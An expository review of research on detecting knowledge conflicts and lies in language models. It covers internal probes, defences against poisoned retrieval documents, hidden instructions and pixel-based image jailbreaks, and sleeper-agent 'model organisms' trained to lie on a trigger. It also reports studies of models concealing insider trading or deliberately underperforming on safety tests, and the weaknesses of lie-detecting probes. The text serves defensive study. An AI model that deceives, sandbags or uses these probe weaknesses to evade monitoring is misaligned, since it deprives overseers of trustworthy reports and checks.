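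Later work supports the main finding, though 90% may be too high. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same model and dataset and reached about 80% at layer 13. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise towards the middle layers in Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* traced conflict through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found similar trends in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from a different developer.

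Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, favour the passage and others memory, so a simpler monitor might track individual heads. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A probe on the whole residual stream doesn't depend on any one head keeping its role.

If the training text contained two versions of a fact, the conflict seems to appear in much later layers. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained GPT-2 XL and three other models on invented biographies. For 1,000 people, two biographies disagreed about a university or an employer, and another 1,000 people had only one biography each. The researchers trained a comparison version of each model without the contradictions. They decoded each layer's activations into a provisional answer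 and measured how uncertain it was. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell at the same rate in both versions until about layer 40. After that, it rose in the version trained on contradictory biographies and kept falling in the other. Pham and colleagues measured uncertainty and did not train a conflict probe, so their result isn't directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues'. Still, it suggests that a detector that uses only the middle layers could miss conflicts that come from planted training text.

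### What else the probes might be reading

Swapping a name can leave signs of editing. A passage that now credits Billy Wilder with *Casablanca* may still say the director was born in Budapest, which fits Curtiz but not Wilder. A probe could learn to detect that mismatch within the passage without relying on the model's memory. Swapping names in passages about invented people would test this, because the model has no memory of them. If the probe still flagged the swaps, it would be detecting the editing. This matters for security because an attacker can write a false page from scratch, with no leftover details to detect.

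Laraspata and colleagues tested whether a conflict probe could detect false answers in a prompt, since these should conflict with the model's stored knowledge. They gave Llama-3-8B about 37,000 questions or dialogues with answers attached, many of them false, and applied the probes they had trained on NQSwap. The AUC stayed close to 0.5, which is chance level. Accuracy fell between layers 15 and 25, where the probes had been good at detecting conflicts. A probe that detected false answers from Falcon-7B's output scores also transferred poorly, with an AUC of 0.66 on that task but only 0.52 on knowledge conflicts.

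Laraspata and colleagues conclude that conflict and falsehood leave different traces. Their experiment can't fully establish this, because it assumed that the model knew the right answers. If Llama-3-8B didn't know them, there was no conflict to find. The probes were also trained on questions with passages, and may not work on other kinds of text. Under either explanation, a probe that a developer trains on edited passages may fail on emails, code and web pages. *That's Deprecated!* notes that most research on conflicts between documents and memory has used question answering, so there is little evidence about how well these probes transfer.

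### Images, text and stored knowledge

Models that also process images have a third source of information, and a longer answer gives a conflict more chances to become active. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, the study that separates objective from effective conflict, tested three such models while they reasoned step by step. Each example contained one of three conflicts:

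- **Image against text.** The researchers paired about 1,000 photographs with descriptions that contained at least three factual errors.
- **Image against stored knowledge.** They used 750 AI-generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand.
- **Text against stored knowledge.** They took 817 questions about common misconceptions and added a list of wrong answers to each.

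The models produced 7,522 answers. GPT-5 divided each answer into short claims and marked every claim as correct or as the result of one of the three conflicts. In 10% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, GPT-5 found no claim affected by a conflict, even though the researchers had put a conflict in every example. Under these conditions, an objective conflict often but not always becomes an effective one. The researchers designed the examples to provoke conflicts, so these rates don't measure how common conflicts are in ordinary use.

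Their probe classifies each token as the model produces it, choosing between "no conflict" and the three types. Only about 4% to 7% of the tokens belonged to a conflicting claim, so a probe could be right most of the time by always choosing "no conflict". To prevent this, training minimises

−Σ_t *w*_t log *P*(*z*_t)

where *P*(*z*_t) is the probability the probe gives to the correct class for token *t*, and the weight *w*_t is larger for conflict tokens.

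A linear probe reached an AUC between 0.93 and 0.99 on whole claims. Each claim's score was the highest probability among its tokens, so one revealing token was enough to identify it. A monitor that runs while the model is writing would not have this advantage, because GPT-5 marked where each claim began and ended only after the answer was complete. For single tokens, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.97.

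The results look much worse when the probe has to classify each token. It missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.71. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer carried a conflict, the probe would flag about 27 of them and about 107 of the other 950, so only about one flagged token in five would carry a conflict. The probe did worst when an image contradicted stored knowledge, missing 67.1% of those tokens.

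Once the probe had detected a conflict, it usually identified its type correctly: for 99.4% of detected tokens when text contradicted stored knowledge, 94.8% when an image contradicted text, and 80.7% when an image contradicted stored knowledge. However, each type of conflict came from its own dataset with its own style of prompt, so the probe could have achieved some of this accuracy by recognising the dataset.

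The labels also make it unclear what the probe detects. GPT-5 marked a claim as "supported" if it was correct, even if the model had considered the false source and rejected it, and most of the claims labeled as conflicts were wrong. The probe may therefore detect that a model is following the wrong source rather than that two sources disagree. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, counted a passage as conflicting whether or not the model accepted it. A security team might prefer a probe that detects when a model follows the wrong source, since it would ignore conflicts that the model resolves correctly, but accuracy at detecting one isn't evidence of accuracy at detecting the other.

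The signal's location also varied between models. It was clearest between layers 15 and 22 in the two 28-layer models, but remained strong as late as layer 39 in the 40-layer model. Developers would have to search for the best layer for each new model.

### Marking conflicting passages in retrieval systems

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and add the most relevant ones to the prompt before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a model use recent information, but also exposes it to anything an attacker puts in the collection. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) introduces ProbeRAG, which uses a conflict probe to mark statements in retrieved documents.

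ProbeRAG uses GPT-4o to split the documents into single statements, then keeps those most similar to the question. Splitting the text helps because irrelevant material blurs the difference between conflicting and agreeing statements. ProbeRAG passes each remaining statement through the model, and a small neural network, the probe, uses the activations to classify whether the statement conflicts with stored knowledge. The probe was trained on an existing dataset that pairs facts with their edited versions. ProbeRAG then puts markers around each conflicting statement.

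The probes for three models were 97% to 98% accurate on new examples from that dataset and 80% to 89% accurate on three other datasets. This is a better sign for transfer than Laraspata and colleagues' result, although all the datasets involve questions with conflicting passages.

ProbeRAG trains the model to pay more attention to the marked statements, on the assumption that the document is right and the model's memory is out of date. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of exactly matching the expected answer on FaithEval, one of the test datasets, from 53.1% to 64.4%. If an attacker had written the document, the same training would make the model more likely to repeat the false claim. A developer could instead use the markers to choose which statements to check against a second source.

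The quality of the probe makes a large difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between the model's answers and the expected ones was 61.7 without a probe and 60.3 with a probe that marked statements at random. A probe with 56% accuracy raised it to 65.7, and one with 87% accuracy raised it to 74.4. ProbeRAG also adds considerable overhead, since it needs a call to GPT-4o to split the documents, an extra pass through the model for the statements, and fine-tuning. Replacing GPT-4o with a small open model reduced the exact-match rate on FaithEval from 64.4% to 59.5%.

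Another approach compares the texts without looking at activations. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks for suspicious wording, contradictions within and between documents, and documents that differ from the rest. It also checks whether the documents support the model's answer. The researchers tested it on four kinds of manipulation, with about 15 manipulated documents in each test.

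| Manipulation | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Adding an instruction to the model | 100% |
| Adding a statement that contradicts the document | 53% |
| Adding misleading qualifications | 20% |
| Replacing a name or number | 0% |

With so few documents, the middle two figures are very uncertain. The true detection rate for contradictions could be anywhere from 30% to 75%. The filter also added about 15 seconds to each query, roughly 17 times as long as ordinary retrieval takes. On a collection of 40 rules for writing secure code, it detected 58% of replaced names and numbers but none of the contradictions.

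The zero in the last row is for replacing a name, the same edit that Zhao and colleagues' probe detected. The new name leaves no sign of tampering that Giri and colleagues' filter can use, but it contradicts what the model has learned. Giri and colleagues conclude that a defence against these edits needs knowledge from outside the documents, and suggest a database such as Wikidata. The model's own memory is another possible source, but only for facts it has learned.

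### Checking an image against the text

Some attackers make small changes to an image's pixels so that a model will answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. An attack that gets a model to ignore its safety training is called a jailbreak. These pixel changes involve no false claims, and a person looking at the image may see nothing unusual.

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents CIDER, a detector for these images. CIDER uses two networks to turn the image and the text into vectors, then measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. An ordinary photograph has little to do with a harmful request, but the attack adds some of the request's meaning to the image. This makes the image more similar to the request, so unexpected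 agreement between image and text is the warning sign.

Similarity alone isn't a reliable guide, because it varies too much from one request to another. CIDER therefore runs the image through a denoiser, a network that removes small irregularities, and compares the image with the text again. It raises an alarm if

similarity(text, original image) − similarity(text, denoised image) > τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. If the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.22 and τ is 0.05, for example, CIDER refuses the request. In an unaltered image, what the image shows should survive denoising, so the similarity should barely change. CIDER makes this comparison after every 50 denoising steps, up to 350, and one large enough fall triggers the alarm.

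CIDER detected about 80% of 800 altered images with harmful requests, and 94% in a test with a different attack. The share of attacks that worked fell from 60% to 0% for the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B and from 57% to 9% for MiniGPT4. CIDER added about one second per input. An earlier detector, Jailguard, took eight to nine times as long as the model took to answer without a detector.

Xu and colleagues set CIDER's threshold so that 95% of unaltered images would pass, but the models' scores on ordinary tasks fell by about 30%. CIDER either refuses an input or passes it unchanged, so it must have refused far more than 5% of these ordinary inputs. This is probably because the researchers chose the threshold using unaltered images paired with unrelated harmful requests. Someone who uploads a photograph of a dog usually asks about the dog, so the image and text agree from the start, and denoising may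 blur the detail that connects them.

Xu and colleagues designed CIDER only for attacks that optimise pixel changes. They also tested it only against existing attacks, so their results don't show how well it would detect attacks by someone who knew how it worked.

Newer detectors look for traces of alteration in other ways. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses features of the image and ignores the text. On equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, it was 87% accurate when the attacker could make only small pixel changes and 98% accurate when there was no limit. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) averages scores from several layers of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and has a second classifier check each alarm. It caught 99.97% of successful attacks of one type, with 27 false alarms in 100,000 normal images.

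### What an alarm is worth

False alarms matter so much because manipulated inputs are probably rare. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is manipulated, that every manipulated input causes a conflict, and that 5% of honest inputs also cause one. Suppose too that the conflict detector is perfect, so it flags every conflict and nothing else. A million inputs would then produce these alarms:

- 1,000 from manipulated inputs
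- 49,950 from honest inputs (5% of 999,000)

Manipulation accounts for 1,000 of 50,950 alarms, or about 2%. A better probe can't raise this share, because the detector has made no mistakes. The other 98% are real conflicts with causes other than manipulation. *ReCon* includes examples of two such causes, facts that change over time and words with more than one meaning. A third is that the model's memory is wrong and the document is right.

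Before the alarm, the odds that an input is manipulated are 1 to 999. A conflict is 20 times as likely in a manipulated input as in an honest one (100% against 5%), so by Bayes' rule the alarm raises the odds to 20 to 999. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times as common it is among manipulated inputs as among honest ones that also conflict.

Suppose the document comes from a source with no track record, someone changed it in the past week, and the same unusual wording appears in several supposedly independent documents. The percentages below are invented to show the calculation.

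| Evidence | Manipulated inputs | Honest inputs | Odds multiply by | Chance of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 100% | 5% | 20 | 2% |
| Unknown source | 80% | 10% | 8 | 14% |
| Recent change | 60% | 10% | 6 | 49% |
| Repeated wording | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |

(From the second row on, the percentages apply only to inputs that conflict, and each row includes the evidence above it.)

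This calculation overstates the combined evidence because it assumes that the pieces are independent. A new website has no track record, and its pages are also recent, so the second fact adds less than the table shows. Requiring all the evidence would also miss most attacks, because only 24% (80% × 60% × 50%) of the manipulated inputs in this example have all three additional signs.

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. A recent change to a document is suspicious if the document contradicts the model's memory about something that doesn't change, such as who directed *Casablanca*. If it contradicts the model's memory about who leads a company, the document may be up to date. Repetition can also be ambiguous, because independent reports from several news outlets are good evidence that an event happened, but an attacker can plant several documents that support each other. *Tracing Target Answers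 in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that identifies the tokens with the most influence on the model's answer and flags a collection when the same tokens recur across documents. A correct answer also recurs across honest documents, so it would help to know whether the repeated claim conflicts with the model's memory and whether the documents have separate origins.

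A 2% chance of manipulation can still justify a minor precaution. If accepting a manipulated input does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of manipulation is above about 1%. The same calculation applies to vomiting after a possible poisoning. At 2%, looking up a second source would be reasonable, but blocking the document would not, because the system would lose about 50 legitimate documents for each manipulated one it stopped.

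How often an alarm is right also depends on where the system gets its inputs. If attackers had manipulated 5% of inputs instead of 0.1%, 51% of the same perfect conflict detector's alarms would come from manipulated inputs. Developers can also reduce false alarms by looking for something that honest inputs hardly ever contain. Wan and Yang's detector looks for traces of the attack itself, which have far fewer innocent explanations than contradictions do. If one image in 1,000 were an attack of the type they tested, nearly 80% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

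### Manipulations that cause no conflict

The example assumed that every manipulated input causes a conflict, but many would not. The clearest case is a false claim about something the model knows nothing about, such as a small company's bank details or an event after its training ended. Published accuracy figures leave this case out, because researchers build conflicts around facts that the model already knows. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which tests whether models mention a conflict in their answer or reasoning, used only questions that every model repeatedly answered correctly from memory. (A model can also mention a contradiction and still follow the bad source.)

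Accurate statements can also mislead, for example by leaving out an important exception or adding qualifications that make a dangerous practice seem acceptable. Giri and colleagues' filter found only 20% of misleading qualifications in its main test and none in the rules for secure code. The filter did not use the model's memory, but a conflict probe might not do much better, since a weakened recommendation may not contradict any particular fact.

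An instruction hidden in a document may not contradict any fact either. For example, "Send the user's files to this address" is neither true nor false. It conflicts with what the user wants, but the probes in these experiments learned to detect disagreements about facts. Detectors that look for instructions where only information belongs suit this problem better, and Giri and colleagues' filter caught all the instructions in its tests.

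A false claim can also agree with the model's memory when both cues share the same error. An attacker could cause this by planting the claim in text that developers later use for training. If the training text also contained the correct version, Pham and colleagues' results suggest that a conflict might appear in the final layers. If it contained only the false version, there would be no conflict to detect.

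A model's answer may show no sign of doubt even when a conflict occurs. *When Context Bites* (2026) found that models often assign higher average probabilities to the words of their answers when a planted document has misled them than when the documents are clean, so treating low confidence as a warning would miss these attacks. The study found that the model's attention is a more useful sign, because it spreads across the relevant documents when they are clean but concentrates on the planted ones during an attack.

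Other defences examine how an attacker's text is written. An attacker may need to add odd strings of words to a planted document so that a search system will retrieve it. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) detects these strings by hiding words and measuring how probable they are given the words around them. This removed over 90% of planted documents while keeping relevant ones. The method can work even if the model knows nothing about the subject, but it depends on the attacker writing something unnatural. A fluent false page about an unfamiliar subject would neither look odd nor contradict what the model has learned, so the system would have to check the page's source or find independent confirmation.

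## Whether a lying model is in conflict with itself

A lying model that answers "London" while representing Paris as the capital of France should have both answers in its activations, much as the word "red" printed in green ink activates two responses in a person. A model that has learned the wrong capital should have only one. A probe that could distinguish these two states would detect lies without anyone needing to know the right answer.

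This hypothesis fails if the model doesn't represent the truth while it answers, or if the mismatch leaves no readable trace. Even a readable trace may look the same as one produced by uncertainty, role-play or obedience to an instruction.

In people, the conflict slows the answer. The true answer tends to come to mind first, and the liar has to suppress it. In 2017, Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies and found that people took longer to lie than to tell the truth, by about one standard deviation. This is a large effect for psychology, but it isn't enough to reliably test a single answer. If the response times for lies and truthful answers follow equally wide bell curves one standard deviation apart, a random lie will still be faster than a random truthful answer about 24% of the time. Difficult questions also slow honest people down, and people who know how the test works can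 partly defeat it, for example by delaying their truthful answers.

### When a probe and an answer disagree

One way to look for lies is to compare a model's answers with what a probe detects in its activations. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cognitive Dissonance* with GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small and now very old models. They trained a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, then compared its results with the probabilities the models gave each answer. With GPT-J, the probe was right 71% of the time on a set of true and false claims, compared with only 50% for the model's output. On yes-or-no questions from web searches, the probe was more accurate by less than one percentage point.

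Other researchers had interpreted such gaps as a sign that models know the truth and say something else. Liu and colleagues checked this by sorting the disagreements according to how confident each side was:

- **The output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.** This is the pattern a lie should produce.
- **The output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.** The probe does better only because it is less overconfident.
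- **One side is confidently right and the other is unsure.** The two are good at different questions.

Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three sets of questions and common only on the true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors. On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. The output therefore contained information that the probe lacked, which would be surprising if the output were just a distorted version of what the probe could read.

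The probe also had an advantage over the models because only it had been trained on labelled examples of the task. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the claims.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case that looks much more like concealment. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. The model answered "yes" every time, and was right 50% of the time because half of the conclusions did follow. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for forms of argument that were not in the probe's training examples.

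The explanation was mostly a badly placed threshold. The model computes a score for each answer and says "yes" whenever the margin between them is above zero:

*m* = score("yes") − score("no")

Suppose the margins are 9 and 8 for two valid conclusions, and 6 and 5 for two invalid ones. The model answers "yes" to all four, but a threshold of 7 separates the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. In the experiment, the margin alone had an AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold to a value set on other forms of argument raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe added almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.99 compared with 0.98 for the margin.

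Comparing a probe with the margin helps to identify the kind of failure. If the probe does well and the margin is at chance, the model represents something that its output probabilities don't express. If both do well, the information is already in the output and only the threshold is wrong. If both do badly, the model may not have worked out the answer. Villuri and colleagues found this last pattern when they asked for an ant's final position after many moves on a grid. The probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54. On short routes, which the model could partly follow, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59.

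### Comparing a liar with a model that is merely wrong

A study of lying therefore needs a comparison in which the wrong answers are the same and only the lying differs. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to make this comparison with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nyoma trained a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger word appears in its prompt. Sleeper agents like this are model organisms, which researchers train to show a behaviour so that they can study it. The sleeper agent learned to answer simple factual questions correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. A separate copy of GPT-2 learned only the wrong answers.

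Nyoma reasons that only the sleeper agent with the trigger has a truth to suppress, so only it should be in conflict. The measure of conflict is called residual rank. At each layer, the activations form a table *H*, with one row for each token and one column for each number in the activation vectors. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks this table into separate patterns and gives each a strength σ, from the strongest pattern to the weakest. Residual rank is the share of the total strength that lies outside the top *k* patterns. With *k* = 8, as in the paper, it is

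*RR*(*H*, 8) = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

where the lower sum covers all the patterns. Nyoma averages the result over the layers. A high value means that eight patterns summarise the activations poorly, which Nyoma interprets as a sign of competing content.

| Condition | Trigger in prompt | Answer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Right | 0.076 | 0.082 |
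| Lying | Yes | Wrong | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Trained only on wrong answers | No | Wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

Residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high in the lying condition as in the model trained only on wrong answers. Because both gave the same wrong answers, Nyoma concludes that the difference reflects conflict with known truth rather than error.

### The trigger word and the length of the prompt

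A simpler explanation is the trigger word, which appears only in the lying condition. The two conditions without it have almost the same residual rank, even though the model answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. This fits Nyoma's theory, but it would also happen if the rank depended on the words in the prompt rather than on lying.

Adding a word can change this measure a lot. A table with eight rows has at most eight patterns, so an eight-token prompt always has a residual rank of zero. With nine tokens and equally strong patterns, the rank is 1 − 8/9, or 0.11. With ten tokens, it nearly doubles to 1 − 8/10, or 0.20. Real patterns are far from equally strong, so these numbers don't show how much the trigger contributed. But the questions were short and the trigger added at least one token, so length alone could produce a difference as large as the one Nyoma reports.

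A fairer comparison would train the second model to give wrong answers to prompts that also contain the trigger. Testing whether that model has any representation of the truth would also help. Nyoma assumes it has none, but GPT-2 had already learned many facts from its original training text, and learning to give wrong answers may not have erased them.

Nyoma acknowledges that residual rank depends on length, and the paper's later experiments address this problem in other models. Three chat models, not specially trained to lie, answered questions either plainly or within a story that required a false answer. The lie had the higher residual rank for every fact tested (18 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 40 in Qwen2.5-7B and 34 in Phi-3-mini). These prompts contained no trigger, but the story made the lying prompts longer.

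To control for this, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with the repeated word "Note:" until they had as many tokens as the lying prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, padding raised the honest rank from 0.160 to 0.179, closing about a quarter of the gap with the lies' rank of 0.238. The lie still had the higher rank for all 20 facts.

Padding the prompt with thirty copies of "Note:" is a weak control for the length of the lying prompt, because the activations for a repeated word are likely to be similar. The copies may add little more than one new pattern to the table, while thirty different words of instruction can add many. A story of the same length that asks for a true answer would be a much better control.

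Nyoma's bluffing game comes closer to this. It uses two prompts of nearly the same length. One tells the model to win by making the user believe something false, without specifying the lie, and the other tells it to help a teammate. The lie had a higher residual rank for all 24 facts that Qwen2.5-7B lied about and all 11 that Phi-3-mini lied about. Telling the models to make their lies sound natural did not reduce the difference.

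This is the best evidence in the paper, and prompt length probably can't explain it. But the instructions differ in meaning, so the measure may detect a request to deceive, whether or not the model then lies. Each model started with 35 facts and did not lie about all of them. Any fact that a model knew and stated truthfully despite the instruction would make an excellent comparison, because the prompt would be the same but the model would not have lied.

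Nyoma's 100% accuracy also comes from a much easier task than monitoring a model. The method receives two responses to one question, exactly one of which is a lie, and picks the one with the higher residual rank. A monitor usually has one response and no honest version to compare it with. Without that comparison, uncertainty can look like lying. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, invented answers to questions the model couldn't answer had an average rank of 0.208, against 0.176 for honest answers. Lies and invented answers were better separated in the other models. They averaged 0.279 and 0.227 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.300 and 0.198 in Phi-3-mini, where they did not overlap.

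Evidence that a lying model still represents the right answer is also limited. Nyoma translated GPT-2's intermediate activations into words from its vocabulary and recovered the right answer in only 5% to 15% of cases. The method is crude, so this doesn't show that the right answer was absent in the other cases. But while the experiment detected a difference between two kinds of run, it didn't establish that a suppressed answer caused the difference.

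Other results in the paper also depend on the prompt. A probe trained on lies in one family of models could detect lies in other families, with an average AUC of 0.93. After padding, transfer still worked between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, but the AUC for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3-mini fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning that the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma leaves this unresolved, since Phi-3-mini may respond unusually to the padding.

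### What lie probes learn from their examples

Most research on lie detection shares Nyoma's difficulty. Models usually answer honestly, so researchers have to tell them to lie, which means the honest and dishonest examples also differ in their instructions.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on short role-play scenarios. They tested the approach on more realistic behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The probe reportedly caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chats. The researchers still did not consider it a robust defence.

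The detection rate was partly due to an error in the released code. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, and found that the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary chats. The method in the original paper gives each chat one average score and sets the threshold so that 1% of chats exceed it. With that method, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary chats. The correction doesn't affect the AUC.

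A larger problem is that a probe can achieve a high AUC without detecting lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, an astronomer who believes the Sun circles the Earth, and a conspiracy theorist. Each model also answered the same questions in its normal role as an assistant. The researchers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant, even if it matched the character's beliefs.

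Most of the earlier probes could separate the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones, but they could have done this by detecting the instruction to play a character. So the researchers also placed the assistant's true answer after the character's instruction, as if the conspiracy theorist had said that the Moon landing was real. With the same instruction before both answers, several of the probes did much worse.

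To find out what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which a true answer lacks some property that usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt includes examples and a scoring rule that reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who does not have to say so.
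- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives each probe's AUC for rating true answers as more truthful than false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe trained on | Separate instructions | Same character instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
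| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Facts, including forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Almost every earlier probe scored far below 0.5 on the compliance test, so it rated "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)". The one exception gave reversed results elsewhere. These probes may be detecting a real conflict between the answer and the instructions, rather than between the answer and the truth. That would be especially misleading when someone tells a model to lie, because only the truthful answer breaks the instruction.

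The last row shows results for von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training examples include questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer. The researchers supply both the right and the wrong answer and label each by whether it is true, so the probe can't succeed by detecting whether an answer follows the instructions. Its AUC stayed above 0.90 in both character tests for all three models. The perfect scores on the last three tests are less impressive, since the researchers designed the probe's training with these problems in mind.

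Other misleading properties probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests, but its AUC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instruction. Something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused the low score.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A truth probe that works on an honest model may do worse than chance once the model starts to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training examples can produce this result, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

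In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret number, either 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the secret number and tell a rival the other one.

| Listener | Secret number | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If the probe's training examples include only allies, the secret number and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could learn either one. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that follows the expected answer ranks every case backwards when scored against the secret number. In those cases, its AUCs for the secret number and the expected answer must add up to 1.

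Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the secret number in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. Both the second probe's success and the first probe's near-perfect reversal are evidence that the activations still encoded the secret number when the model lied.

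The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret number, and the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. A model that lies about something it has to remember or work out might be harder to probe. When Jayabahu made models infer the number, none of them deceived reliably, so the experiment couldn't test this.

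The same ambiguity affects experiments that order a model to say the opposite of the truth. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements truthfully or incorrectly. On simple statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% to 10% when the instruction was deceptive. Probes could still predict whether the model would say "True" or "False", most accurately near layer 14.

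Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the facts and switches its answer later. But when a model reliably says the opposite of the truth, a probe that predicts its answer also predicts the truth once its labels are reversed. The results therefore fit either a stored truth and a separate false answer, which would be an internal conflict, or a single representation of the answer the model is about to give, which would not.

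Long and colleagues found that deceptive instructions changed the activations much more than truthful ones did, with sharp changes around layers 10 to 15. These are close to the layers where Zhao and colleagues' probes best detected conflict between a passage and memory in a similar model. The overlap may mean that lying involves a similar conflict, but an instruction to be dishonest could change the activations there without creating a conflict about the particular fact.

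### Establishing what a model believes

To label an example as a lie, researchers need to know what the model represents as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that many standard examples don't show this. They compare some of these examples to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The owner wrongly believes the dog needed the toilet, but the dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened.

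The same doubt applies to sleeper agents. Training may leave the model's belief unchanged and teach it to contradict that belief when the trigger appears, or it may teach the model that the trigger changes which answer is right. In the second case, the sleeper agent in Nyoma's experiment would not be suppressing anything.

It can also be unclear whether a model is lying when it plays a role. One common test tells a model that it is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with descriptions of its rigid posture and calm face, as if it were writing fiction, and an author who gives a character false lines isn't lying to the reader. Smith and colleagues asked models about prompts from this test, and most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real users.

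Instructions can also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen when questioned, and usually stopped only when given strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. In the security scenarios, by contrast, models almost always gave their real identity when the researchers told them to stop role-playing. Gemini may therefore have been sincerely mistaken about being Qwen, even though it gives a different answer in other conversations.

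Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Asking the models directly is not a reliable way to find out. Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for many of these organisms, falsely confessed to hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of answers, even when it had not been trained in them. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

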